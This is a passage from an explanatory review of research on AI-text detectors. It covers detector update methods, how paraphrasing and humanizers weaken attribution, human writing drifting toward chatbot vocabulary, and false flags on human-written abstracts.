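Updating RidgeFT took a few seconds, compared with about 50 minutes for full retraining. Its average F1 across six sources was 0.886, against 0.849 for the best competing method. In one test, it did almost as well with only 5% of the new model's texts. It correctly classified 95% to 98% of human texts.

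Accuracy declined as more models were added, with F1 falling from 0.965 for 6 sources to 0.779 for 18. Sun and colleagues expect that the frozen network will eventually need replacing, because it can't make distinctions it never learned. Paraphrasing had a larger effect, cutting the share of machine texts that RidgeFT traced to the right model from 89.6% to 26.4%. Including paraphrases in the initial training raised this share to 60.4%. RidgeFT may have attributed some of the remaining texts to the wrong language model, which would still count as a success if the task were only to detect machine writing.

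RidgeFT makes it easier to keep a detector up to date with publicly released models, because anyone can generate labelled text from them. It doesn't help with a model or disguise that the developer doesn't know about. Learning from a batch of unlabelled text is more useful in those cases.

### People who talk like chatbots

Chatbots may now be speeding up the drift in human language. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words typical of ChatGPT in unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. They predicted how often each word would have appeared without ChatGPT from other words that had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the prediction between 13 and 18 months after the release.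 It later fell to 15% below the prediction, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common.

Their experiment gives stronger evidence of the cause. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people talked with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. This shows that people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary for at least a few minutes, and the podcasts suggest that some of it lasts longer.

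The effect also appears in writing and in languages other than English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words GPT-4.1 overuses became more common in real news writing, while comparable words did not. Some of those articles may have been partly machine-written, so this is weaker evidence that journalists themselves have changed how they write.

Some human writing has moved towards machine style and then back, though. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) measured how much more predictable a text was to a recent language model than to one trained only on text from before 2022. By mid-2023 this gap had grown by 23% in Discord messages and 15% in arXiv papers. It then fell from its peak by 18% and 12% respectively, which would put both almost back where they started. Of 2,100 Discord users, 370 moved clearly towards the newer style, 866 changed moderately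 and 442 kept away from it. Doshi and Li suggest that some writers were deliberately avoiding machine style, but they didn't ask any of the writers.

Machine writing could also become more like human writing. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram often classified text from base models as overwhelmingly human, but not text from the same models after instruction training. The detectors seem to respond largely to the style that instruction training produces. If developers trained models to avoid that style, today's detectors would lose much of what they rely on. This wouldn't prove that machine and human writing had converged, because a new detector might still detect other differences.

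### What an unlabelled batch can't settle

Adaptation is hardest when human and machine writing change at the same time. Suppose a phrase that was absent from all the known texts appears in 30% of this month's essays. A detector that starts from known human writing will treat the phrase as a sign of a machine, while one that starts from known machine writing will treat it as a sign of a person. The phrase might come from a new chatbot or a popular video, and a larger batch of essays won't show which. Ren and colleagues tested the two kinds of change separately but not together.

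Recent text verified as human-written would help detectors adapt, but it is scarce. In the study by Karr and colleagues, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Nobody recorded how the abstracts were written, so it is unclear whether many of the later authors used a chatbot or the detectors are mistaking newer human writing for machine text. Either explanation could also account for Pangram flagging 27% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2% of the recent chemistry abstracts. Developers can pay people to write under supervision, but Ren and colleagues note that paid writing will differ from what people write for their own purposes.

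Adaptation also does little for a single accused writer. A detector can judge a student's essay better with a batch of other people's essays, because they may reveal the current chatbot's habits. But this evidence is about the group, and the student may share some of those habits without having used a chatbot. The verdict could also depend on who else submitted work that week, and a later version of the detector might reverse it. Drafts, or a conversation about the essay, would be better evidence of who wrote it.

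None of these methods detects deception. Disguising honest text can make it false, and a style detector would not reveal the error. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) checked names, numbers, dates and quotations in the output of 11 commercial humanizers. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any.

A review site could try the same approach on lies by comparing a batch of new reviews with reviews from confirmed guests and looking for what is unusual. It might well find 40 fake reviews that one seller had ordered from the same chatbot, because they share a source. For the same reason, it could just as easily flag reviews by 40 honest guests who had used that chatbot to tidy their English. Fake reviews would be much harder to detect this way if each writer invented a stay in their own words.
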